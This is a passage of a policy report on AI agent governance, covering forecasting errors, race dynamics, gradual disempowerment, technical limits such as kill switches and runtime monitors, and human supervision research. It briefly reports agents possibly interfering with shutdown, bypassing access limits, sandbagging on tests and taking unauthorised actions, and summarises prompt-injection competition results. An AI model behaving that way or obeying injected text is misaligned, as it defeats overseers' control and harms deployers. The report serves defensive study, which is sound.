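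Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. On METR's measure, most forecasters expected agents to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but agents did so in April. The length of task agents can complete doubles once or twice in eight months, and a government relying on that forecast would have lost up to a third of the lead time needed for a law that takes two years.

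Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own, so the sample is not representative. Forecasters did better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, on a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace their own aggressive scenario had predicted, or 75% on later data. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

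This evidence suggests that lead times are hard to judge and that recent errors in capability forecasts were mostly in the dangerous direction. It doesn't imply that governments should regulate everything at once, because rules become entrenched too. A poorly targeted early law can outlive its purpose because firms have built compliance departments around it.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that deployment is heading toward a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a sufficiently capable AI system already has, or could get, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears, such as misalignment or a malfunction. They compare this state to a bomb that sits harmlessly until something ignites it.

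People can bring this about by giving a capable agent broad permissions in a sensitive place. They may misjudge the risk, accept it to get a more useful agent, or feel they have to keep up with a competitor. An AI system could also bring it about by bypassing the limits on its access. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state one way or another, because capabilities will keep improving and the rewards for granting wider access will grow with them. Limits that a careful deployer sets today would then erode. Their argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it.

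An incident with ordinary software suggests that Stix and colleagues are right about access. The security company CrowdStrike had deep permissions on millions of Windows computers, and in July 2024 one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million of them. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, well above the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, so the incident was severe but not very persistent. Still, customers had granted that access for good reasons, and a malfunction was enough to cause the damage. They may well grant similar access to agents, which could be harder to interrupt.

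The claim has much less support for the catastrophes at the top of their scale. Nobody knows which capabilities or permissions would be enough to cause one. The definition helps little because it identifies the state by what the system could cause, which people might be able to confirm only afterwards. Stix and colleagues accept that they do not know when society will cross the threshold.

They also argue that most paths out of this state end in loss of control, since somebody would have to guarantee that no malfunction ever occurs. But a malfunction is not inevitable if safety improves quickly enough. With a constant 1% chance of a triggering malfunction each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%, however long the state lasts.

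However, the overall risk rises with the number of systems. If each of a hundred independent systems has a 0.1% chance of a trigger per year, the chance of at least one trigger within ten years is 63%. Stix and colleagues add that a system's risk changes whenever its capabilities, permissions or surroundings do, so a lack of incidents under last year's conditions is weak evidence of safety under this year's. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the risk will shrink by itself. For a society already in this state, they propose holding disaster in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits and emergency plans that last as long as the state does.

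### Why firms deploy anyway

A firm can foresee all of this and still deploy. Suppose two firms each have an agent that is not yet safe enough, and each decides whether to deploy or wait. The table shows their payoffs, with firm A's first.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B waits, firm A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and get 2, when each would have got 3 if both had waited. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

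Suppose a firm that deploys unsafely is caught with probability *p* and then has to pay 2. Its expected cost is 2*p*. Deploying gains a firm 1 in either column, so waiting is better only when 2*p* > 1, that is, when the firm expects to be caught more than half the time. For a liability of *L*, the condition is *pL* > 1.

A probability of one half is hard to reach, because catching a firm takes several steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm's agent, and show that the deployment was unsafe. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, *p* is 0.51 and the liability is barely enough to deter the firm. If tracing succeeds only half the time, *p* drops to 0.32, and the liability would have to exceed 3.1 to have the same effect. Identifying agents and keeping logs therefore matters in practice, because a liability rule deters little if nobody can tell whose agent did the damage.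 A higher penalty can make up for poor tracing only if the firm can pay it.

Liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) argues that a harm arising from thousands of interactions between agents may have no single actor behind it. He compares Europe's focus on individual models with banking regulation before the financial crisis, which examined each bank but overlooked the banking system as a whole.

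The game leaves out repeated interaction, which could help firms hold back. Each firm could threaten to deploy permanently if the other deploys first. With these payoffs, this threat can keep both waiting if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. That is a reasonable assumption for two established companies, but not for a company that expects this year's lead to be decisive. The dilemma also depends on both firms being better off when both wait, so it disappears if early deployment brings large benefits and little harm.

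In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a higher-stakes race in which several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system does not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them.

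When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* > Δ/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level to Δ/*e* or below, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

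The race model therefore adds a remedy that the two-firm game lacks, which is to make rivals mind less about losing to each other so that they can take more care. Like every scheme of damages, it is limited because nobody can collect them after a large enough disaster. Liability suits the deleted database and perhaps the multi-billion-dollar outage, but the worst outcomes need a measure that works beforehand, such as a licence.

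Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This somewhat supports Anthropic's reason for its redactions, but it is a weak argument against openness about safety, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead. A regulator needs to know who deployed what and under which limits, and firms could disclose that without publishing their research methods.

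### Losing control by reasonable steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of control that, unlike the game, includes no moment when somebody decides to deploy. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to them, even if people legally keep all their votes and property rights.

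People can give up control to AI agents through steps that are each sensible. If a planning office hands agents a tenth of its remaining work every year, always the part the agents do best, its staff will do 35% of their original work after ten years, though no one ever decided to give up control. Reversing this gets harder each year because the people who knew the work leave. Losses of control in the economy and in government also reinforce each other, since companies that depend less on workers may press governments for rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any AI system seizing power. Fortunato similarly concludes that delegation separates formal authority from effective control over time.

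Critics doubt several of these steps. Pensioners and shareholders already have influence without working. If individual AI systems do what their users want, users can ask them to read budgets, spot abuses and organise opposition, which might make citizens harder to ignore. Work may also change without disappearing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

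Kulveit and colleagues can answer that an agent which loyally serves one user also competes on that user's behalf, so loyal agents could still lead to an outcome nobody wanted. They liken the danger to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained answerable to its voters. If the analogy holds, the outcome depends a good deal on whether the institutions or the wealth came first, which is a reason to care about the order of governance and deployment. The analogy does not show that disempowerment is likely. The theory is also hard to refute, because for years a society that was slowly losing control would look much like one that was merely automating. Only measurements of actual dependence could begin to distinguish them.

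In November 2026, AI leaders argued about how much decision-making power humans should hand to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving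 a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction holds for any single delegation. People do not lose self-government by letting a car drive itself, for example. But the planning office also delegated only tasks, and by the tenth year those tasks together looked a good deal like governing. Wang and Altman prefer to keep "humans in charge", but that principle does not specify how many of the underlying tasks can be delegated before the people at the top are approving results they cannot judge.

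### Whether to wait, extend autonomy in stages, or adapt

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code without human-set constraints, but they do not oppose agents in general. Agents that leave the important steps to people may provide much of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

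The main advantage of this position is that it applies before society depends on fully autonomous agents, which, as Collingridge argued of technology in general, would make them harder to remove. It is also easier to defend than a promise to slow down later, when every firm has customers to lose. But the line is hard to draw, because an agent that runs its own code is far less risky in a sealed environment than with access to a payment system. A firm that respects the line alone gets the payoff of 1, so the line also needs an enforcer who can catch the firms that cross it.

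Others would extend autonomy as evidence accumulates. An agent starts with few permissions and short tasks, and is given more permissions and longer tasks if it works without serious faults. The UN panel leans toward this approach when it calls for evaluation standards to mature alongside deployment instead of after it. The approach keeps early mistakes small, lets people learn from real use, and doesn't require anyone to guess today which agents will be safe in five years. It also treats autonomy as something a deployer can later reduce.

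Good evidence of an agent's reliability accumulates slowly. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. A thousand agents doing ten-minute tasks would finish that many in five hours. If each task takes a week, they need 30 weeks, and by then agents may be able to handle tasks at least twice as long. A new model restarts the count. These figures also hold only if someone notices every failure. Staged deployment therefore works well for short tasks whose results people can check and undo, but it is least informative for long tasks, where the pressure to grant more autonomy is greatest.

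Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into adapting to AI. They regard AI as transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but think that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including industry critics who mainly want to slow AI down. They also criticise people who would preserve existing institutions as they are. They agree that slowing change can provide useful time, but want a wide range of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

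There is a strong argument for making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and if they do, no single developer's restraint can protect anybody for long. A bank that can reverse fraudulent payments, or a power grid that can run by hand, is safer whichever model causes the trouble, and these safeguards don't depend on predicting when it will come. The researchers' own tests give them some reason to think there is time, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced on open-ended problems. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such problems and on tasks that are easy to verify.

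The argument is also most vulnerable to change over time. Todd's scores suggest that a weakness found in one year's agents is a poor guide to the next year's, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. Resilience also depends on having something left to recover with. It can help people recover from a wiped database and probably a bad outage, but it offers little protection against an event they cannot interrupt, so a limit set in advance makes most sense for the few uses where one failure could be irreversible. Finally, someone has to pay for resilience before a failure happens. A hospital that wants to be able to go back to drawing up its own rotas needs a person who still practises doing it, and in every year without a failure, cutting that job looks like a way to save money.

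## Laboratory tests: technical limits on AI agents and how well they hold

A company that wants to be able to stop an agent or undo its work must arrange this before anything goes wrong. Much of the engineering is familiar, because banks and software firms have long restricted what their own staff and programs can do. It is less clear how well the same limits hold for an agent that works for hours, reads text from strangers and hands tasks to other agents.

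A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for agents. An agent should have only the access it needs (least privilege), an identity that others can trace and records that people can audit. Before release, developers and deployers should validate the agent, test it against attacks and check that it stays stable among other agents. Once it is running, somebody should confirm that it still behaves as it did in testing, and people should be able to interrupt it, understand its decisions (legibility) and review the important ones. The list collects measures that developers and governments already agree on recommending, so it is good evidence of what practitioners consider sensible but weaker evidence that the measures work. The principles cover only agents that malfunction or that somebody misuses or compromises, not an agent that works exactly as its engineers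 built it and pursues the wrong goal.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker receives 50 invoices every working day. Its agent reads each one, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pays it through the company's bank. This takes about 20 actions per invoice, or 1,000 a day.

Stix and colleagues propose deciding what such an agent should be able to do by looking at its deployment context, then its affordances, then its permissions. The deployment context combines a system's purpose with its environment. For example, a system that transcribes archive documents for an army and one that helps it choose targets share an environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. They call a context high-stakes when a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and when complexity or lack of time could let the malfunction spread before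 anybody responded. Paying furniture invoices falls well short of this, but a hospital that used the same agent to pay for its oxygen would have more risks to consider.

For each affordance, the company asks whether the task requires it and what else the agent could do with it. The agent needs to read the mailbox where invoices arrive, but it does not need to send email, browse the web or open cloud accounts. Cloud accounts could let it obtain computing power or raise its own privileges. Permissions then limit how the agent can use the affordances it keeps. It may read the register of approved suppliers but not edit it, and it may pay only the accounts listed there. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions. It would therefore be sensible to let only someone outside the daily work extend the agent's permissions.

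The framework's main advantage is that people can use it without first knowing which capabilities are dangerous, but each restriction also removes something useful. The table uses invented figures to show how this might look for the furniture maker.

| Limit | Setting | Failure it catches | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | At most $5,000 per invoice and $60,000 a day, to registered accounts only | A payment to a stranger, or one with an extra zero | Four larger invoices a day wait for a person |
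| Traceable identity | The agent's own login, which expires after 15 minutes | A payment in somebody else's name | About a second per renewal |
| Action log | A record of every step, which the agent cannot edit | A duplicate payment, found afterwards | Almost none for the agent, an hour a week for a reader |
| Staged release | Drafts only, until 3,000 invoices have gone through cleanly | A systematic mistake, such as reading euros as dollars | Twelve weeks |
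| Runtime check | A separate program halts unusual payments | A sudden change in behaviour | One false alarm every two days |
| Pause and shutdown | Finance staff and the bank can each stop payments | A fault still in progress | None until somebody uses it |
| Rollback | Payments wait in a queue until 4 p.m. | A mistake that somebody notices the same day | A few hours per payment |

### How the limits work

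Least privilege is most dependable when software outside the model enforces it. For example, when an agent sends a payment request, the payment system checks the amount and the account. These checks apply whatever the agent concludes, and even if someone has manipulated it. Permissions can also be limited to a task, so that the agent can pay an invoice only while working on that invoice. But least privilege cannot prevent mistakes within the agent's permissions, such as paying the right supplier $800 for chairs that never arrived.

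Traceable identity means that the agent has its own credentials, which specify whom it acts for and what it may do. These credentials expire quickly, and the agent cannot pass them on. If the agent uses the finance manager's login instead, neither the bank nor anyone reading the log can tell whether the agent or the manager acted.

An action log records what the agent read, which tools it used and what they returned. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. A log prevents nothing by itself, and it needs protection too because it contains account numbers. A complete log can still be unreadable, which is why legibility is a separate principle. A reviewer with 1,000 entries a day needs a short account of what the agent planned and why it made each payment, but the model's own description of its reasoning is not always faithful.

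In a staged release, the company first runs the agent on last year's invoices, then lets it draft payments for staff to send, and then lets it pay small sums itself. If 3,000 invoices go through without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 will go wrong. At 50 invoices per working day, reaching 3,000 takes twelve weeks. An agent can also be moved back a stage. Amazon Web Services recommends that systems automatically drop to a lower level of autonomy after a security event.

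An agent's behaviour can change after release even if nobody alters the model, because it may keep notes from earlier sessions. If it wrongly notes that one supplier's invoices need no delivery check, it will repeat the mistake every day. Runtime checks compare the agent's behaviour with how it behaved when the company approved it, and examine new notes before they enter its long-term memory. They must run separately from the agent so that they don't depend on its reports. They also produce false alarms, and a check that wrongly halts 1% of good payments would interrupt this company every other day.

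Rollback groups related actions into a bundle that software can reverse as a unit. Reversal is easy for an entry in the company's accounts but often impossible for a completed bank transfer. The queue avoids this problem by keeping each payment reversible for a few hours. This is probably the best trade-off in the table, because a supplier who expects payment within 30 days will hardly notice the delay. The same delay would not work for an agent that trades shares.

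### Why stopping takes more than a switch

Suppose a clerk shuts down an agent just after it has ordered the payment for invoice 31 but before it has recorded it. When somebody restarts the agent the next morning, it finds no record of the payment and pays the invoice again. The usual remedy is to give every payment a unique reference, so that the bank refuses a second order with the same reference. The company also has to decide whether "stop" means finishing the current invoice or halting at once. Unless the stop command also freezes the payment queue, payments scheduled for later that afternoon will still go out.

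Operators have useful options short of shutting an agent down. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a sequence of steps that starts with slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with permanent shutdown.

The agent may also have handed work to sub-agents. If each agent can start five others and the chain can go three levels deep, one agent can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 more. A command that stops only the original agent leaves the rest running. Anthropic's service for managed agents therefore limits both how deep delegation can go and how many agents can run at once.

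Ending a program does not cancel its authority to make payments. If its login lasts eight hours, a leftover sub-agent or a thief who has copied the credentials could keep using it until it expires. A 15-minute login shortens that period, and the bank can end access altogether by revoking the credentials.

All this assumes that the agent will not interfere with the stopping mechanism. Theory and the shutdown tests cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI give some reason to doubt that. Singapore's guidance on agents recommends putting the kill switch in a separate control system that the agent cannot alter.

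A company using an AI agent can stop only its own copy. If the fault lies in the model, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every customer, although this might halt payments at thousands of companies at once. The UN panel describes such a developer's ability to reduce misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient", and that of an open-weight developer as "almost none". Because developers cannot withdraw open-weight models already in use, no foreign supplier can cut users off. A furniture maker might reasonably prefer an open-weight model for that reason, even though nobody can recall the copies that criminals run.

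### How small errors add up

If each action succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, a run of *n* actions is error-free with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per action, the furniture maker's daily run of 1,000 actions would be error-free with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is about 92 of 250 working days a year. For 99% of days to be error-free, the agent could make only one error in about 100,000 actions.

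Catching errors may be easier than preventing them. If a check finds and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to one in 10,000 and the share of days without an uncorrected error rises to 90%. The simple formula therefore underestimates this share for any agent that can notice its own mistakes or works alongside something that can.

It also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that coding agents' failures cluster at a particular stage of the work, and that agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail. It also describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, processing over 20 million tokens, or fragments of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and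 rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to running out of memory.

Clustering changes what a company should prepare for. If the furniture maker's agent makes an average of one error a day, but the errors come in bursts of ten, about 90% of days have no errors and the rest have at least ten. A circuit breaker is more likely to catch a burst than a single mistake, but a pilot is more likely to miss bursts than errors spread evenly over time, since a trial of 20 working days would have a 14% chance of containing no burst.

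In one customer-service test cited by *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 61% of tasks on a single attempt and 25% on every one of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 2%, so some tasks must be reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. *Beyond pass@1* also reports 23,392 runs of its own, in which reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks got longer and more complex. This seems worse than the simple formula *p*ⁿ predicts, since *p*ⁿ falls more and more slowly as *n* grows.

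Tasks that an agent solves only sometimes are difficult to test, because one success reveals little about the next attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent operating a computer with OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks.

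Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models are more reliable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general tasks involving web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

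Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from success. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Reliability improved only slightly, but the latest models were more accurate and broke far fewer rules than those from two years earlier. Developers have released stronger models since, so the accuracy results will go out of date fastest.

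Two of the findings matter to anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, according to the AI judge that marked the transcripts. Models also did not become consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. Their stated confidence became a better guide to whether they had succeeded on customer service tasks, but not on the general tasks, and for some of the newest models it got worse. A company that sends a person only the invoices its agent marks as uncertain relies on this ability. A fixed rule, such as sending a person every invoice above $5,000, is cruder but does not depend on it.

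### Hijacking through text

An agent receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it can mistake text in a document for instructions. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The furniture maker's agent, for example, could follow instructions in an invoice to do something other than pay a legitimate bill.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office tools, coding and operating a computer. An attack succeeded if it made the agent carry out a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's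 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 200 different documents to a model with even the lowest rate, 0.5%, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, eight documents would give about an even chance. Attackers can also reuse successful strategies, some of which carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models. However, the participants knew far more than most criminals would, because they could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A company that normally gets 50 invoices a day would also be likely to notice 200 strange ones.

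Other tests found much higher success rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, on tasks centred on legal work, attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and in 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Running the models in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, made little difference, with rates of 65.0% and 12.5%. These higher figures do not show that agents have become easier to hijack, because the competition counted every attempt, including those of beginners, and usually required the attack to stay hidden.

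A model's weaknesses can also lower its attack success rate. In the *DTap* tests, attacks on the open model OSS-120B succeeded 30.9% of the time, well below the rate for GPT-5.2, because OSS-120B often overlooked the hostile text, and a better memory might have made it less safe.

Models seem to be improving. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for these attacks had declined over time. But the furniture maker's choice of model matters less than the spread of results suggests. If its payment system pays only registered accounts, no hostile invoice can send money to a stranger, even if two-thirds of them hijack the agent. Without that rule, one in ten hostile invoices could do so even with a model that resists nine attacks in ten. The rule doesn't stop a dishonest supplier who is already registered, so the delivery check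 is still needed.

### When agents deal with other agents

A second agent can check the first, but it may help less if both run on the same model. At 99.9% accuracy per action, the furniture maker's agent gets about one invoice in 50 wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of the mistakes would reduce this to one in 500, or about one every ten days. But suppose both agents run on the same model, and the model cannot detect half of the mistakes in either role. The checker then misses that half and a tenth of the rest, which leaves about one wrong invoice in 90, or one roughly every other day. A checker built on a different model, or ordinary software that compares three numbers, might do better for less money.

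Agents from different companies can also cause errors together even when each behaves sensibly. If the supplier's billing agent gets no confirmation, it may send the invoice again under a new number, and the furniture maker's agent may pay it again. The UN panel distinguishes such miscoordination from conflict and collusion between agents, and considers methods for assessing agents underdeveloped.

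The experimental evidence on interacting agents is much thinner than for single agents. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus cites early work in which agents took unauthorised actions for people other than their owners and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. It also cites tests at Microsoft that found risks that appeared only at the level of a whole network, such as false information growing as it spread. These results show that such failures can happen, but they do not give companies a rate to use in their calculations, which the hijacking tests are at least meant to provide. In the meantime, caps on what any one agent can spend or start limit the damage without anyone having to predict how the agents will interact.

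### Why passing a test is not enough

Sample size is the simplest problem. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan took 85 records of agents at work, inserted hostile text into each and replayed it from that point on the model under test. Even if none of the 85 attacks had succeeded, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 3.5%. The report advises caution in comparing models, since replaying one model's work on another can produce odd behaviour, and Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Anthropic's Claude models.

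A larger sample would not account for attackers adapting to defences. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. Because criminals look for weaknesses that a test missed, a good result on resisting hijacking is less likely to last than a good result on avoiding an ordinary fault, such as misreading euros.

The agent and its surroundings can also change after testing. For example, a supplier may redesign its invoices, the company may add a tool, or the agent may accumulate notes that no tester saw. The UN panel also warns that a model that recognises a test could perform below its ability, either because it was instructed to or by its own choice.

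Tests can also understate how well agents perform. Of the 50 original airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. They found that agents were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that the agents' confidence matched their results better. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong.

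Limits outside the model are easier to test than the model's behaviour. If a payment system caps transfers at $5,000, an engineer can try to send $5,001, confirm that the system refuses it, and expect the same result if the model is later replaced. Someone may still misconfigure the system or carelessly raise the cap, but an ordinary audit can find those mistakes even if the auditor doesn't understand how the model works.

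### What a single company cannot provide

The furniture maker can set a spending cap, keep a log and release its agent in stages on its own, but traceable identity works only if the bank can read the agent's credentials. A bank may deal with agents from thousands of customers, and it can't learn a separate scheme for each. Parts of a shared scheme already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, and the internet company Cloudflare verifies signatures from agents using parts of the same standard. Such a signature shows where a request came from, but not whether the finance manager authorised this payment. Showing that requires a common way to express whom an agent acts for and within what limits. The United States began an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and China is drafting its own standards for agent identity. If the two countries' standards are incompatible,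 a bank in one may be unable to identify an agent with valid credentials from the other.

Rollback also works only within the company's own systems. Once a payment leaves the queue, getting it back depends on the sender's and recipient's banks and the rules between them. In a dispute over a duplicate invoice, two companies would have to combine their agents' logs, which is much easier if both record events in the same format.

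Independent testing needs access that only developers can give. One promising method uses a model's internal activity to estimate things such as whether it is being honest. The UN panel says outsiders can assess such tools on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Sharing is possible when somebody organises it, as Dziemian and colleagues did after the hijacking competition. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. Tests of how different companies' agents behave together would need a similar go-between, because commercial secrecy makes developers reluctant to arrange them with a competitor.

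## Experiments on people: how well humans supervise automated systems

Several of the furniture maker's technical limits depend on people. A clerk has to approve invoices above $5,000, and somebody has to read the log and catch mistakes before the payments go out at 4 p.m. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this kind of work, and researchers now run similar experiments with AI agents.

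### Three ways to supervise

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, or set limits in advance and let the agent work within them. Most companies will combine these approaches, but each requires something different from the supervisor.

| | Approving each action | Monitoring and intervening | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
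| Information | What the action will do, and which earlier steps led to it | What the agent is doing now, and what normal work looks like | What the task requires, and what could go wrong |
| Time | A pause before every action | Enough warning to understand the problem and act | Some hours before the agent starts, and more after each review |
| Skill | Judging a request in its context | Staying alert, and being able to take over the work | Turning wishes into rules that software can enforce |
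| Authority | To refuse, without a penalty for slowing things down | To stop the agent without asking anyone | To withhold permissions that colleagues want |

A human supervisor may lack either the information or the authority to intervene. For example, a clerk may be allowed to refuse a payment but unable to see the delivery record, while a night operator may see a fault but have to phone a manager before acting.

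### What automation did to earlier supervisors

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report whenever it took a double step, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each later half hour.

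The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one happens. People are bad at watching for failures, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. The operator also tends to take over when conditions are abnormal, and so needs more skill than before.

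Later experiments found that people become less watchful when a machine is reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator while supervising an automated system that monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of them. People therefore did worst when the system's reliability was constant and they had other work to do, which is the situation of many people who use agents.

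Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with 80 students in a flight simulation. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

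In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour, without time pressure. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds, or between 3 and 29 if they had been reading. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. Someone who takes over from an AI agent after three hours lacks a driver's immediate view of the situation and has to work out what the agent has already done.

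### How often people approve

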